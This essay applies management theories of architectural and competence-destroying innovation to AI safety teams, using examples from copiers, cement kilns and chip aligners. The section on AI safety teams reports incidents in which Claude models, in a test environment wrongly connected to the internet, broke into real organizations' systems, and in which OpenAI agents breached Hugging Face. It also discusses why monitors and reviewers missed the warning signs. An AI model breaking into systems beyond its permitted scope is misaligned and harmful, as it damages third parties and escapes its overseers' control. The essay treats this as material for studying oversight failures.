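# Competence-destroying and architectural innovation: when experience helps or hinders AI safety teams

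## What experience consists of, and how it can become a handicap

Organizations get better at a task by repeating it, and that experience usually gives them an advantage over newcomers. Two theories from the study of industry describe technical changes that remove or reverse the advantage. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued that some large advances build on the skills established firms already have, while others, which they called competence-destroying, require skills those firms lack. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) describes changes that look much smaller, in which familiar parts are combined in a new way. Both theories bear on AI safety teams, which work inside or outside AI developers to test models for dangerous behaviour, train models against it or study its causes. Such a team may have spent years on one kind of AI system when developers move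 to another.

Henderson and Clark begin with Xerox, which invented the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s its competitors began to offer copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than the traditional machine. The new copiers required little new science or engineering, and Xerox had enormous experience in the business. Yet Xerox took almost eight years, with several false starts, to bring out a competitive small copier, and in that time it lost half its market share. RCA had similar trouble with radios. Its engineers built a prototype of a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. Sony then used the small radio to enter the American market, and for many years it relied on technology licensed from RCA.

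Xerox's losses also had another cause. In 1975 the company settled an antitrust case with the US Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to license its more than 2,000 copier patents to any firm that wanted them. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) finds that other firms then filed more patents in the technologies the settlement had opened up. Almost all of the increase came from Japanese companies, which turned towards smaller desktop machines. Between 1972 and 1977 Xerox's share of net new placements (a different measure from the one behind the "half" figure) fell from nearly 100% to under 20%. Mamrak traces the effect to established firms with copier patents of their own and finds no benefit for start-ups.

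The fall in market share is therefore weak evidence that experience hurt Xerox, since a monopolist that loses its patent protection will probably lose share whatever its engineers know. The eight years are better evidence, because although the settlement let rivals in and the litigation used up executives' time, neither took away Xerox's ability to design a small copier.

### Parts and the links between them

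Henderson and Clark explain delays of this kind by distinguishing two types of knowledge. Component knowledge covers the separate parts of a system and the ideas behind each, while architectural knowledge covers how the parts interact and fit into a working whole. Their standard example is a room fan, which has a blade, a motor, a guard, a control system and a housing. Knowing how to build a good electric motor is component knowledge, and knowing how large a motor a given blade needs is architectural knowledge.

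A technical change can upset either sort of knowledge, both or neither, and this gives a two-by-two matrix.

| | Ideas behind the parts stay the same | Ideas behind the parts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links between parts stay the same** | Incremental innovation: a better blade or a stronger motor | Modular innovation: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone |
| **Links between parts change** | Architectural innovation: a portable fan replaces a ceiling fan | Radical innovation: central air conditioning replaces fans |

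Central air conditioning would threaten a maker of large ceiling fans because it uses compressors and refrigerants, which involve whole technical disciplines the firm has never practised. A portable fan would seem much less threatening, because the firm already makes largely the same blade, motor and controls. But a portable fan is much smaller, and its motor and blade sit together in the room. The size of the motor, the dimensions of the blade and the amount of air the fan can move constrain one another in new ways, and the weight of the housing starts to affect the blade's performance. A designer who relied on the old rules of thumb about these relationships would get some of them wrong.

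Henderson and Clark caution that the differences between the four types of innovation are matters of degree. An architectural innovation often starts with a change to one part, such as its size, that creates new interactions with other parts. The change is architectural because the idea behind each part stays the same.

Incremental innovation tends to strengthen incumbents, the organizations that built their experience on the technology in use before the change. Radical innovation hurts them, but in a way they can easily see, since nobody at a fan company would think they already understood refrigerants. With an architectural innovation, much of what the incumbent knows still applies, but some of it no longer does and some of it misleads, and the incumbent has to work out which is which. A newcomer has less to sort through because it starts on the new technology without that experience.

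### How knowledge of the links drops out of sight

Henderson and Clark argue that the way technologies mature leads firms to mostly stop thinking about their architectural knowledge, so even an experienced firm may not know it well enough to revise it.

When a technology is new, firms usually have not agreed on how to design it. Early cars had gasoline, electric or steam engines, steering wheels or tillers, and bodies of wood or metal. Firms have to learn about many possible parts and ways of combining them until the industry settles on a dominant design, an arrangement of parts that it accepts and stops reconsidering with each new model. For the car, this was a gasoline engine, mounted on a frame rather than on the axles, that drove the wheels through a transmission and drive train. Firms then competed by improving the parts, and a firm that wanted to succeed concentrated on learning that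 one design in depth.

Once the arrangement is stable, knowledge of it settles into an organization's routines. Henderson and Clark name three places where it collects:

- *Communication channels.* People talk to those whose work affects their own. If the motor group and the blade group share a supervisor and meet every week, the meeting embodies what the firm has learned about how motors and blades interact.
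- *Information filters.* These are learned habits of treating some signals as important and ignoring others. The designers of a fan's controller may find that they need to know the motor's torque and power but almost nothing about its materials, and they stop paying attention to materials.
- *Problem-solving strategies.* Engineers try first what worked before. A firm may learn that the best way to a quieter fan is to look at how the motor and the housing interact, and go there directly next time.

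All of these save effort because nobody has to think them through again. Henderson and Clark compare using them to riding a bicycle. Engineers stay aware of their component knowledge because they are always working to improve the parts, but their architectural knowledge becomes implicit.

In the 1970s, a carmaker began to use a stronger, lighter steel for body panels. Its engineers designed a hood from the new steel by their traditional methods, and in testing it resonated with the engine's vibrations. Those methods had always worked with the traditional steel, although no one quite knew why. They had prevented a vibration problem that the engineers didn't know about.

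Incumbents then face two delays. The first is in recognizing that the links have changed, because signs of the change reach them through filters and communication channels that developed around the old links. In the fan company, the motor and blade designers keep meeting every week and may learn that they have been discussing the wrong things only after a design fails. Something similar happened with the jet engine. Established aircraft makers understood that they needed expertise in jet engines but missed how the engine would interact differently with the rest of the plane, and Henderson and Clark count this among the reasons for Boeing's rise.

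Once an incumbent recognizes an architectural innovation, it has to build new architectural knowledge. Newcomers must build it too, but they can organize themselves around the new design from the start. An incumbent will be tempted to patch its existing channels, filters and strategies, which takes less work than replacing them, and it may not be able to tell which ones need patching. Henderson and Clark tested this account on makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to make computer chips, where industry leadership changed hands repeatedly.

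The account assumes, as an acknowledged approximation, that an organization's knowledge and structure come to mirror the structure of its product. Later research mostly supports this for firms. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies that compared technical dependencies with ties between people, such as communication or a shared employer. Of the descriptive studies of industries and firms, 70% gave strong evidence of mirroring, 22% gave partial support and 8% gave none. Colfer and Baldwin also describe a "mirroring trap", in which a firm organized around the current architecture falls victim to a new one that arises outside its boundaries. The hypothesis had less support in open collaborative projects, most of them in software, where 56% of the descriptive studies did not support it. They suggest that digital tools let people coordinate without the ties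 that firms rely on.

### What an AI safety team knows

No published study appears to apply these ideas to AI safety teams, so describing such a team in Henderson and Clark's terms is an extrapolation. It has some basis, since Henderson and Clark expected their argument to apply beyond product design, wherever a task consists of interlinked components within a fairly stable framework. In *Measuring Competence?* (1994), Henderson and Cockburn applied a similar distinction to research. They measured "component" and "architectural" competence at ten large drug companies and found that together the two seemed to explain a significant part of the differences in research productivity. The doubt about mirroring also applies to AI safety teams. Those at AI developers work inside firms, but they work on software with digital tools, and it is unclear which of Colfer and Baldwin's groups they resemble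 more.

A safety team's component knowledge covers its separate methods:

- building evaluations, which are sets of test tasks that show what a model can do or is inclined to do;
- red-teaming, which means attacking a model or its safeguards on purpose to find weaknesses;
- safety training, which changes how the model itself behaves;
- classifiers, which are automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests, outputs or actions;
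- interpretability tools, which let researchers inspect a model's internal state.

A researcher can be very good at any one of these and know little about how they fit together. All of them appear in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how it responded to a series of security incidents during testing.

Architectural knowledge is knowledge of how the parts fit together, and it includes knowing which result informs which decision. Anthropic runs cybersecurity evaluations before it releases a model and uses the results to design the model's safeguards. It runs these evaluations with the usual safeguards off to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that this is safe only if the test environment keeps the model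 contained. So the team's method for choosing safeguards depends on a belief about what is inside the test environment.

Such beliefs are also architectural knowledge, and this one was false. In the evaluations, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment, the environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew it. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations.

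A team also has settled expectations about whom to tell when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a communication gap before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. An internal team had seen warning signs in late May, but their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July.

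Channels, filters and strategies all have plausible counterparts in these cases. The gap at OpenAI concerns a channel. A filter may have been at work when a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff judged that the evaluation did not need to stop. Similarly, Anthropic reports that human reviewers in its training process dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Anthropic's standard strategy for keeping a test safe was to configure the environment correctly, and it concedes that it had been relying largely on that single layer of defence.

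These episodes are consistent with the theory but don't test it. Dismissing an alert can be sensible when most alerts are false, and both new and long-established teams can misconfigure a network. None of the episodes shows that a newcomer would have noticed the problem sooner.

### What "slower" means for a safety team

Saying that experience makes a safety team slower than a newcomer requires a measure of speed. The two measures that matter are how long a team takes to recognize a new kind of failure and how long it takes to have a method that works on it. These correspond to the two delays of incumbents.

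Anthropic's case gives a rough minimum for the recognition delay, which is the time between a shift and the moment an organization understands what has changed. The earliest of the company's three incidents took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure of its own incidents on 21 July gave Anthropic a reason to look. It began on 23 July, and by the next day it had identified all three in a review of 141,006 test runs. The full delay was probably longer than three months, because models had presumably become able to do this kind of damage before one of them did it.

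When Anthropic later assessed the incidents, it had recognized the failure but still lacked a dependable way to catch it. It wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. It has since added evaluations that target the behaviour directly, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope, but it says that reliably identifying the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult.

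The industrial studies mostly use market share to show who fell behind, but market share is only a rough measure for safety teams. Customers choose a model largely for its price and usefulness, so a developer can gain share while its safety team falls behind. Even for Xerox, market share reflected both the engineers' slowness and the loss of the patents. Research productivity, which Henderson and Cockburn used, is closer to what a safety team is meant to achieve. It would be better still to record when each team recognized a problem and when it had a working method for it, but those dates are hard to collect and easy to misread. A failure usually becomes public only if someone finds it and chooses to publish it, so a team that searches its records and reports what it finds can look worse than one that never searched.

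## Cement, minicomputers and airlines: changes that build on skills and changes that replace them

Tushman and Anderson (1986) tested their theory of competence-destroying and competence-enhancing change on three American industries, following each from its beginnings to 1980. The industries were Portland cement, the ordinary cement in concrete; minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of their day; and scheduled passenger airlines.

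To find the large steps, they chose one measure of performance for each industry and tracked the best figure from year to year. For cement it was the daily output of the largest kiln, for minicomputers the speed of the processor, and for airlines the number of seat-miles that the most capable plane in service could fly in a year. The best figure rose slowly in most years, and they counted the innovation behind any occasional jump as a discontinuity. They judged separately whether the new technology built on existing firms' know-how or required different know-how, since the performance figures couldn't show this.

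Tushman and Anderson expected incumbents to lead when a change built on existing know-how. "The rich are likely to get richer", they wrote in a passage quoted in an Open University course, and fewer firms would enter the industry while more would leave. After a competence-destroying change, they expected both more entrants and more exits by established firms. AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, reports that the data supported all the basic hypotheses. Newcomers tended to introduce the competence-destroying changes and existing firms the competence-enhancing ones. Exits should rise after both kinds of change, so a wave of failures among old firms is poor evidence of which kind has occurred, and the number of entrants is more informative.

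Tushman and Anderson also compared published forecasts of industry growth with actual growth, and found that the forecasts missed by more after both kinds of discontinuity than before. So even a firm whose skills survive a change has to plan with worse forecasts for a while. Demand also grew faster after a discontinuity, and the firms that introduced it grew faster than the rest. These effects weakened over successive discontinuities.

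The airline data contain no example of competence-destroying change, as AcaWiki points out, so everything the study found about it comes from cement and minicomputers. Airlines switched from propellers to jets during the period, but they operate planes and don't build them. Utterback writes in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* that one firm's new product is often part of the next firm's production process. A jet airliner was a new product for Boeing. An airline that bought one had to retrain its pilots and mechanics, but it could keep its routes, schedules and way of selling tickets. Anyone who classifies a change therefore has to specify whose skills they mean.

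### Two changes in the cement kiln

Cement makers heat limestone and clay until they form hard lumps, called clinker, then grind the clinker to powder. *kiln control*, part of an online history of British cement kilns, gives a burning time of four to five days for a chamber kiln, an older static type that worked in batches. The rotary kiln is a slightly sloping cylinder that turns while a single large flame burns at its lower end. In early versions, the raw material took three to six hours to pass through, and the fuel and air took about ten seconds.

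When cement makers moved from chamber kilns to rotary kilns, the ingredients and the product stayed the same, so a firm could still use what it knew about quarrying, mixing, grinding and selling. But the kiln burner, who controlled the fire, was used to setting up a batch and waiting days for the result. In a rotary kiln he could see what was happening and had to react continuously, and years of practice with batches gave him little preparation for that. The rotary kiln was competence-destroying by Tushman and Anderson's definition because the burner had to relearn the skill at the centre of the process, even though much of the firm's other knowledge stayed useful.

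The people who made the rotary kiln work came from a neighbouring trade. *Early rotary kilns*, from the same history, dates the first workable patent to 1885 and the first successful kiln to 1892, in the United States. The Navarros, who were the first to succeed in making Portland cement in a continuous rotary kiln, had already run a rotary furnace in 1886. It worked in batches and burned natural cement, which comes from rock that already contains roughly the right ingredients. This fits the prediction that outsiders introduce competence-destroying changes, but the Navarros had relevant experience, which may have helped them more than experience with static kilns would have.

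Rotary kilns took over quickly in Britain after the first successful one in 1900. *Innovation Trends* reports that even the earliest had five times the output of a batch kiln, and that by 1912 fewer than 100 rotary kilns were producing more than all the static kilns together. Many plants had kept their static kilns in reserve as "insurance", so some owners of the old technology did make the switch. A competence-destroying change makes skills obsolete, but a firm can survive the loss of an important skill.

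The plants gave up their reserve kilns after a second change, the move to longer kilns, which was competence-enhancing by the same definition. In 1900 the standard rotary kiln was 60 feet long, and many people doubted that a longer one was worth building. By 1901 Thomas Edison was planning 150-foot kilns, which *long wet kilns* says met with general derision. His kilns started work in 1905 and proved much easier to use and more economical, and other producers soon moved to longer ones.

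A firm that already ran a 60-foot rotary kiln could apply nearly everything it knew to a longer one. Material still moved down a turning cylinder towards a flame, and an operator still watched and adjusted the burning. The new problems were in engineering, because equipment that large was hard to build. A firm that had only used static kilns would have had to learn both the continuous process and the larger machinery. The gap between experienced and inexperienced firms should therefore have widened.

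Edison himself fits the theory less well. He had entered the cement business only a few years earlier, and some of the doubters presumably knew more about rotary kilns than he did. Tushman and Anderson describe tendencies across firms, so one inventor doesn't refute their claim. But the episode suggests that a change can build on what incumbents know and still look foolish to them.

### Whether incumbents lacked skill or commitment

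The computer industry raises a more serious doubt about whether incumbents fall behind because they lack the new skills. Utterback (1993), in *Radical Innovation*, repeats a journalist's tally of how late IBM, the leading mainframe maker, was to new kinds of machine. Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the minicomputer 11 years before IBM did. Apple was four years ahead with the personal computer, and Sun Microsystems three years ahead with a workstation based on RISC, a simpler and faster processor design. Yet IBM's own laboratory had invented RISC and was years ahead of others in developing it.

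These dates concern IBM's entry into new kinds of computer, whereas Tushman and Anderson studied jumps in performance among minicomputer makers. The tally also covers only one company, and only the changes it was late to. But Utterback draws the same lesson from many cases of discontinuous change. He finds that technical resources do little to distinguish the invading firms from the threatened ones. Most threatened firms take part in the new technology, often from a leading position, but they still commit most heavily to the old one.

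He relies partly on a study by Cooper and Schendel of established firms threatened by new technologies. These firms typically improved the old technology while investing heavily in the new one, but they usually failed to build a lasting position in the new one. They kept making new commitments to old products even after sales had begun to fall rapidly. Cooper and Schendel attribute this to decision-makers whose skills and influence depended on the old products.

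Digital later showed the same hesitation. By the late 1980s it had a very successful line of machines, the VAX, and it invested in RISC late and half-heartedly. Sun also had an established line based on an older processor design, but it launched a new family around its own RISC chip in 1989 and by 1991 was putting all its effort into that family. Utterback takes this comparison from research by Susan Walsh Sanderson. Both companies faced the same technical change, so its effect on skills can't fully explain why they responded differently, although Digital had a larger existing business to protect.

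Cooper and Schendel's explanation and Tushman and Anderson's are compatible. A manager may protect a product line because her own expertise would lose its value without it. But the remedies differ. Training or hiring helps a firm that lacks a skill, but it does little for one that has the skill in its laboratory and won't commit to using it.

### The contest between designs after a breakthrough

After a discontinuity, firms rarely settle at once on how to build the new product. In 1990, Anderson and Tushman traced what followed discontinuities in cement (1888 to 1980), glass (1893 to 1980) and minicomputers (1958 to 1982). They describe a cycle in which a breakthrough opens an "era of ferment", when rival versions of the new technology compete with one another and with the old technology. The era ends when a dominant design emerges, and a long period of small improvements follows until the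 next breakthrough.

*Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, the paper that reports this work, makes two predictions about skills. The first is that ferment lasts longer after a competence-destroying change than after a competence-enhancing one, and gets shorter with each successive competence-enhancing change, because firms that share know-how have less to disagree about. The second is that newcomers introduce the eventual standard after a competence-destroying change, while existing firms introduce it after a competence-enhancing one. Anderson and Tushman found that both the length of the ferment and the type of firm that introduced the standard depended on how the breakthrough affected existing competences.

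They also found that the breakthrough itself never became the dominant design, which the history of cement kilns makes plausible. The first successful rotary kiln dates from 1892, but producers still disagreed in 1901 about how long kilns should be, and Edison's kilns then changed what they built. Static kilns, the older technology, were also improving. The Schneider kiln, a static kiln that ran continuously, reached Britain in 1900 and spread rapidly for a time. A firm that had mastered the first rotary kilns would have had to keep learning for more than a decade.

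Most of the technical progress in the three industries came during these eras of ferment, but sales always peaked after a dominant design had emerged. The dominant design also performed below the best available at the time. Early firms could therefore learn when there was most to learn, but some of what they learned was about designs the industry later abandoned.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Anderson and Tushman limit their claim about a single standard to cases in which patents are not a significant factor. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers disagree about what a dominant design is and whether to look for it in a whole product or its parts. They list one study in which aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, after which variety increased. They also ask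 whether a dominant design causes the changes in an industry or results from them. If weak firms are leaving for other reasons, the survivors' design will look dominant only because the alternatives have gone.

### The danger of circular reasoning

A theory of why incumbents fail is of little use if the only sign of a competence-destroying change is that incumbents failed. The historian Jill Lepore raised a similar objection to Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, in which products that at first look inferior later displace established ones. Knowledge Problem's *Critiquing the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* describes her complaint that the theory takes an established company's failure as proof that it did not disrupt, so no failure could count against the theory.

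Tushman and Anderson are less open to the charge because they define their two classes by skills, not by which firms survive. A static-kiln burner's experience was poor preparation for a rotary kiln whether or not his employer survived. Their predictions about who introduces a change and how many firms enter and leave could therefore, in principle, fail. Hindsight can still bias the classification, because a researcher sorting old innovations usually knows the outcome and "new skills" is a loose term. Nearly every large advance requires some new skill and leaves some old ones in use, so someone who knew that newcomers had won could easily give more weight to the skills that changed.

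Evidence from cancer research suggests that a careful researcher can judge whether an innovation destroys incumbents' competence separately from how well the incumbents fare. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two breakthroughs in cancer drug discovery that destroyed incumbents' competence to a similar degree, but incumbents fared better in one than in the other. If innovations were classified by their results, these two could not be in the same class. The paper argues that predicting research performance also requires judging how readily incumbents can acquire the new competence. It separates research performance from market share, which incumbents may keep because of complementary assets, such as a sales force, that a firm needs to make use of its core technology.

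An assessment of AI safety teams would run the same risk, particularly if the assessor already knew which team had found a dangerous behaviour first. A fairer test would start by listing the skills a team uses. People who did not know the outcome would then judge which of those skills still work on the new kind of system and how easily the team could acquire any others it needs. No one would compare the teams' results until those judgements were complete.

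### Technical competence and market competence

Such a list would often be mixed, because one change can make one department's knowledge obsolete and another's more valuable. When a cement works adopted the rotary kiln, the burner had to relearn his job, while the sales staff had the same product to sell and probably more of it.

A year before Tushman and Anderson's paper, Abernathy and Clark (1985), in *Innovation*, offered a way to record mixed effects. They classify an innovation by its effect on a firm's technology and production and by its effect on the firm's links with markets and customers. This gives four types, which they illustrate from the history of the American car industry. The examples in the table below are not theirs.

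| | Links to customers survive | Links to customers break |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical competence survives** | Regular: a longer rotary kiln | Niche creation: the minicomputer, for a maker of mainframes |
| **Technical competence loses its value** | Revolutionary: the first rotary kilns | Architectural: radio broadcasting, for a telegraph company |

Abernathy and Clark use "architectural" for an innovation that departs from established production and also opens links to new users. Henderson and Clark later gave the word its narrower meaning of a new arrangement of familiar parts, although Kim Clark co-wrote both papers.

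Separating technical skill from knowledge of customers helps explain IBM's long delay over minicomputers. IBM knew how to build computers, so a classification by technical skill alone would have put it in a strong position. But early minicomputers went largely to laboratories and engineers, who wanted a cheap machine they could run themselves, while IBM's business depended on organizations that wanted a large system with extensive software and support. On this reading, IBM's technical competence survived, but its knowledge of customers was much less useful. Utterback and Linsu Kim found that discontinuities threaten a firm more when they break both market links and manufacturing links than when they break only one. They also thought a discontinuity was less threatening if it expanded the market than if it replaced an existing product.

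This is only a partial answer to the problem of mixed effects. "Technical competence" covers several skills, and the cement works shows that one can lose its value while another keeps it. Listing each department or skill separately would deal with that. The list would also need an entry for architectural knowledge to account for architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense, which enhances and destroys competence at once.

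## Photolithography: four changes of leader in one industry

Henderson and Clark tested their theory on the makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. The ideas behind an aligner's main parts barely changed between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, but manufacturers rearranged the parts four times, and each time a different company took the lead.

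A chip begins as a small area on a wafer, a thin slice of silicon or another semiconductor. The chipmaker coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and shines light at it through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The chipmaker can then strip away the resist that the light has changed. The remaining pattern determines where the next step adds or etches away material. One chip may need up to twenty rounds of this, and each layer has to line up precisely with the last. A machine called an aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds both still and exposes the resist.

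Some factories first positioned wafers by hand. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Rick Heim* (2012), Heim, a technician at RCA in the 1960s, describes operators who nudged each wafer into place under its mask with a finger while looking through a magnifying glass. That was good enough for power transistors, which had large patterns. According to Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), aligners could print features 10 to 15 microns across by the late 1960s (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). The most important measures of an aligner were the smallest feature it could print, the share of wafers that came out right, and the number of wafers it could handle in a given time.

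Henderson and Clark collected research costs and sales revenue for every aligner development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial product began, to 1986. Between March 1987 and May 1988 they also interviewed over a hundred people, including, where possible, the senior design engineer on each project and a senior marketing executive at each firm. They wrote a short history of each firm's projects, sent it to the people they had interviewed and to others who knew the firm well, and discussed its accuracy by telephone.

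### The four new arrangements

The first commercial machines were contact aligners, which pressed the mask against the wafer and used the mask's shadow to transfer the pattern. They were simple and quick, but the contact could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. The proximity aligner, introduced in 1973, held the mask a small distance above the wafer. More wafers came out usable, but light spread out in the gap and blurred the edges of the shadow, so some fine detail was lost. The gap now had to be the right width and even during exposure, which depended on how the mechanism that set it fitted together with the rest of the machine.

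The scanning projection aligner, or scanner, used mirrors to project an image of the mask and scan it across the wafer, whereas earlier aligners relied on the mask's shadow. The scanner's performance therefore depended on how the optics interacted with the other parts.

The first-generation stepper projected the image through a glass lens onto one small area of the wafer, then moved the wafer and exposed the next area. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, a scanner's mask had to be the same size as the printed circuit, and such masks were becoming very hard to make. A stepper could shrink the image, so its mask could be five or ten times larger than the circuit. But the stepper needed many exposures for each wafer, so its speed depended on both the area the lens could cover, which determined the number of exposures,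 and the energy of the light source, which affected how long each one took. The stage that carried the wafer also had to work closely with the alignment system.

The second-generation stepper had larger lenses and aligned the mask and wafer separately at each site. The number of wafers it could handle now depended on its calibration and stability. Engineers also had to manage the relationship between the lens and the mechanical system to control distortion.

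The table gives each generation's sales leader and its share of total inflation-adjusted sales of that type of machine from 1962 to 1986. The last column shows how the previous generation's leader did with the new machine.

| Machine | Link that became critical | Leader's share | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Gap-setting mechanism and the rest of the machine | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
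| Scanner | Optics and the other parts | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | Lens area and light source; stage and alignment system | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Lens and mechanical system | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

All of these machines were still on sale in 1986, so their shares were not final, especially for the second stepper, which was still new. But no leader came close to keeping its position. Canon did best, with a scanner that Chip History's *Canon* describes as well liked in Japan, though few sold elsewhere at first. Perkin-Elmer and Canon fought over the scanner in court, and the dispute ended in continuing royalty payments.

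Henderson and Clark report that in nearly every case the established leader invested heavily in the next generation of machines but had little success.

### How Kasper misread the proximity aligner

Kasper Instruments was founded in 1968, and by 1973 it was a small, profitable company with about half the market for contact aligners. It had several skilled and imaginative designers. In those five years they reduced the smallest feature its machines could print from 15 microns to 5.

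In 1973 Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. Nearly half the aligners it sold from 1974 onward had this feature, but customers rarely used it. Proximity printing became widespread only when chipmakers adopted Canon's machine in the late 1970s. Kasper's sales fell steadily until it left the industry in 1981.

Contact and proximity aligners differed in how precise the gap-setting mechanism had to be. In a contact aligner, the mechanism separated the mask and the wafer while the operator lined them up. The two then came back together for the exposure, and the contact kept them parallel, so a slightly inaccurate or unstable mechanism hardly affected the printed pattern. In proximity mode there was no contact to correct the error, so the mechanism had to place the mask at exactly the right height and hold it parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure.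 Whether it could do that depended as much on how it fitted into the machine as on its own design.

Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine extension of its product line and slightly modified the existing mechanism. The modified mechanism was not accurate or stable enough, and customers complained.

Kasper misunderstood the complaints. A poor match between mask and wafer can come from the gap-setting mechanism or from the chipmaker's own processing, which can distort the wafer. Processing error had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners, so Kasper blamed it again. The company was sure that its mechanism was adequate and spent very little time improving it. Kasper's habit of blaming processing is an example of an information filter, and it had served the company well for years.

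Kasper could probably have checked whether processing was causing the misalignment. Its machine could work in both contact and proximity modes, so a customer could have run similar wafers through the same process in each. If the misalignment appeared mainly in proximity mode, processing was unlikely to be the cause. The test would have been imperfect because proximity mode gives a blurrier image. Kasper would also have needed some doubt about its mechanism to think of trying it.

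Kasper had another chance to notice when Canon's machine arrived. A team at Kasper evaluated it and called it "merely a copy" of their own, since it had the same parts and functions. The team used the criteria Kasper had developed for its own aligners from its experience with contact machines. They missed Canon's main advance, a redesigned gap mechanism, because the mechanism counted for little under those criteria.

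Henderson and Clark acknowledge that some of what Kasper lacked was ordinary component knowledge. It didn't know how to build a more accurate and stable mechanism. But its designers had tripled the precision of their aligners in five years, and they might well have solved that problem if they had thought it worth working on.

### Perkin-Elmer's forecast and GCA's execution

Perkin-Elmer led the industry with its scanner in the late 1970s, when steppers appeared. Its engineers compared the two technologies and accurately forecast how the parts of each would improve, but they failed to see that better resists, better lenses and other developments would combine to give the stepper a decisive advantage.

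Two formulas in Henderson's 1994 paper help to show how such a mistake is possible. The first gives the smallest image an aligner can focus, so a lower figure is better:

smallest image = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture is a measure of the size of the lens, and k depends on the resist and other conditions. The second formula gives the depth of focus, the margin above and below the wafer surface within which the image stays sharp:

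depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

A larger lens therefore prints finer detail, but the depth of focus shrinks faster than the detail does. A scanner's mirrors were hard to make with an aperture above 0.167. At that aperture, with the usual 0.436-micron light source and k at 1, the smallest image was about 2.6 microns and the depth of focus about 7.8 microns. Chipmakers in the early 1980s wanted a depth of focus about three times the size of the smallest image, and the scanner just met this requirement.

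A stepper's glass lens could be larger. At an aperture of 0.43, which Henderson uses to show the effect of later lenses, the smallest image falls to about 1 micron and the depth of focus to about 1.2 microns. That depth of focus was far too small by the standards of the early 1980s. Someone who forecast the lens correctly but held everything else fixed could reasonably conclude that chipmakers would have no use for it.

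Chipmakers then learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the smallest image. Better resists and tighter process control also lowered k to about 0.8. With both changes, the larger lens could print features of about 0.8 microns, while the same improvement in k would take the scanner only to 2.1 microns. The scanner could still gain from light of a shorter wavelength, which its mirrors handled easily. This worked example illustrates how accurate forecasts for separate parts can produce a wrong forecast for the whole machine. The figures are not Perkin-Elmer's own calculation, and the changes arrived gradually during the 1980s.

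Some of this was hard to foresee, because it depended on resists made by other companies and on chipmakers changing how they worked. Experts across the industry also misjudged how far optical aligners could improve. Semiconductor Digest counts at least eleven attempts to introduce a new kind of lithography tool, many of them disappointing. X-ray lithography was launched with great fanfare in 1978, the same year that the first aligners with the larger glass lenses appeared, and it never entered mainstream production. A leader that rushed into every new technology would have wasted a great deal of money, so Perkin-Elmer's caution probably looked more reasonable then than it does in hindsight.

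GCA overtook Perkin-Elmer with the first stepper. It at first called Nikon's second-generation stepper a copy, as Kasper had done with its rival's machine. GCA eventually recognized the threat fully, but it still couldn't build a machine that matched Nikon's.

Henderson and Clark attribute much of this to how GCA had organized its engineers. It grouped them by machine part, and communication between the groups followed the design of the first stepper. The engineers could push each part to its limits. Nikon's advantage came largely from a new way of integrating the optical system with the rest of the aligner, and few people at GCA were responsible for understanding such interactions.

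The two failures call for different remedies. Perkin-Elmer might have benefited from a group that studied how changes in resists, lenses and chipmakers' methods would affect one another. GCA needed to reorganize its engineering, and an earlier warning would have helped only if the company had used the extra time to do so.

### Too little investment or too little to show for it

An incumbent can fall behind because it spends too little on the new technology or because its research is less effective. Economists have tended to stress the first explanation. A firm that already sells the old product gains less from a new one than a newcomer would, because some of the new sales replace its existing sales. Organizational theorists put more weight on the second explanation.

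The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that newcomers will do well when a change is "radical". *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2013) points out that the word means something different in each. In the economic sense, a change is radical if customers prefer the new product as a substitute for the old one. In the organizational sense, it is radical if it destroys the firm's technical competence. Henderson and Clark's matrix uses the word in a third, slightly different sense, for an innovation that changes both the parts and the links between them.

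*Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation* (Henderson, 1993) used the aligner industry to separate the two explanations in its title. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, all the innovations in Henderson's data were incremental in the economic sense, but some were radical in the organizational sense. If incumbents did badly with the latter, fear of losing their own sales was unlikely to be the reason.

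She found support for both theories. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the economic theory predicts. But when they tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'. So a larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap.

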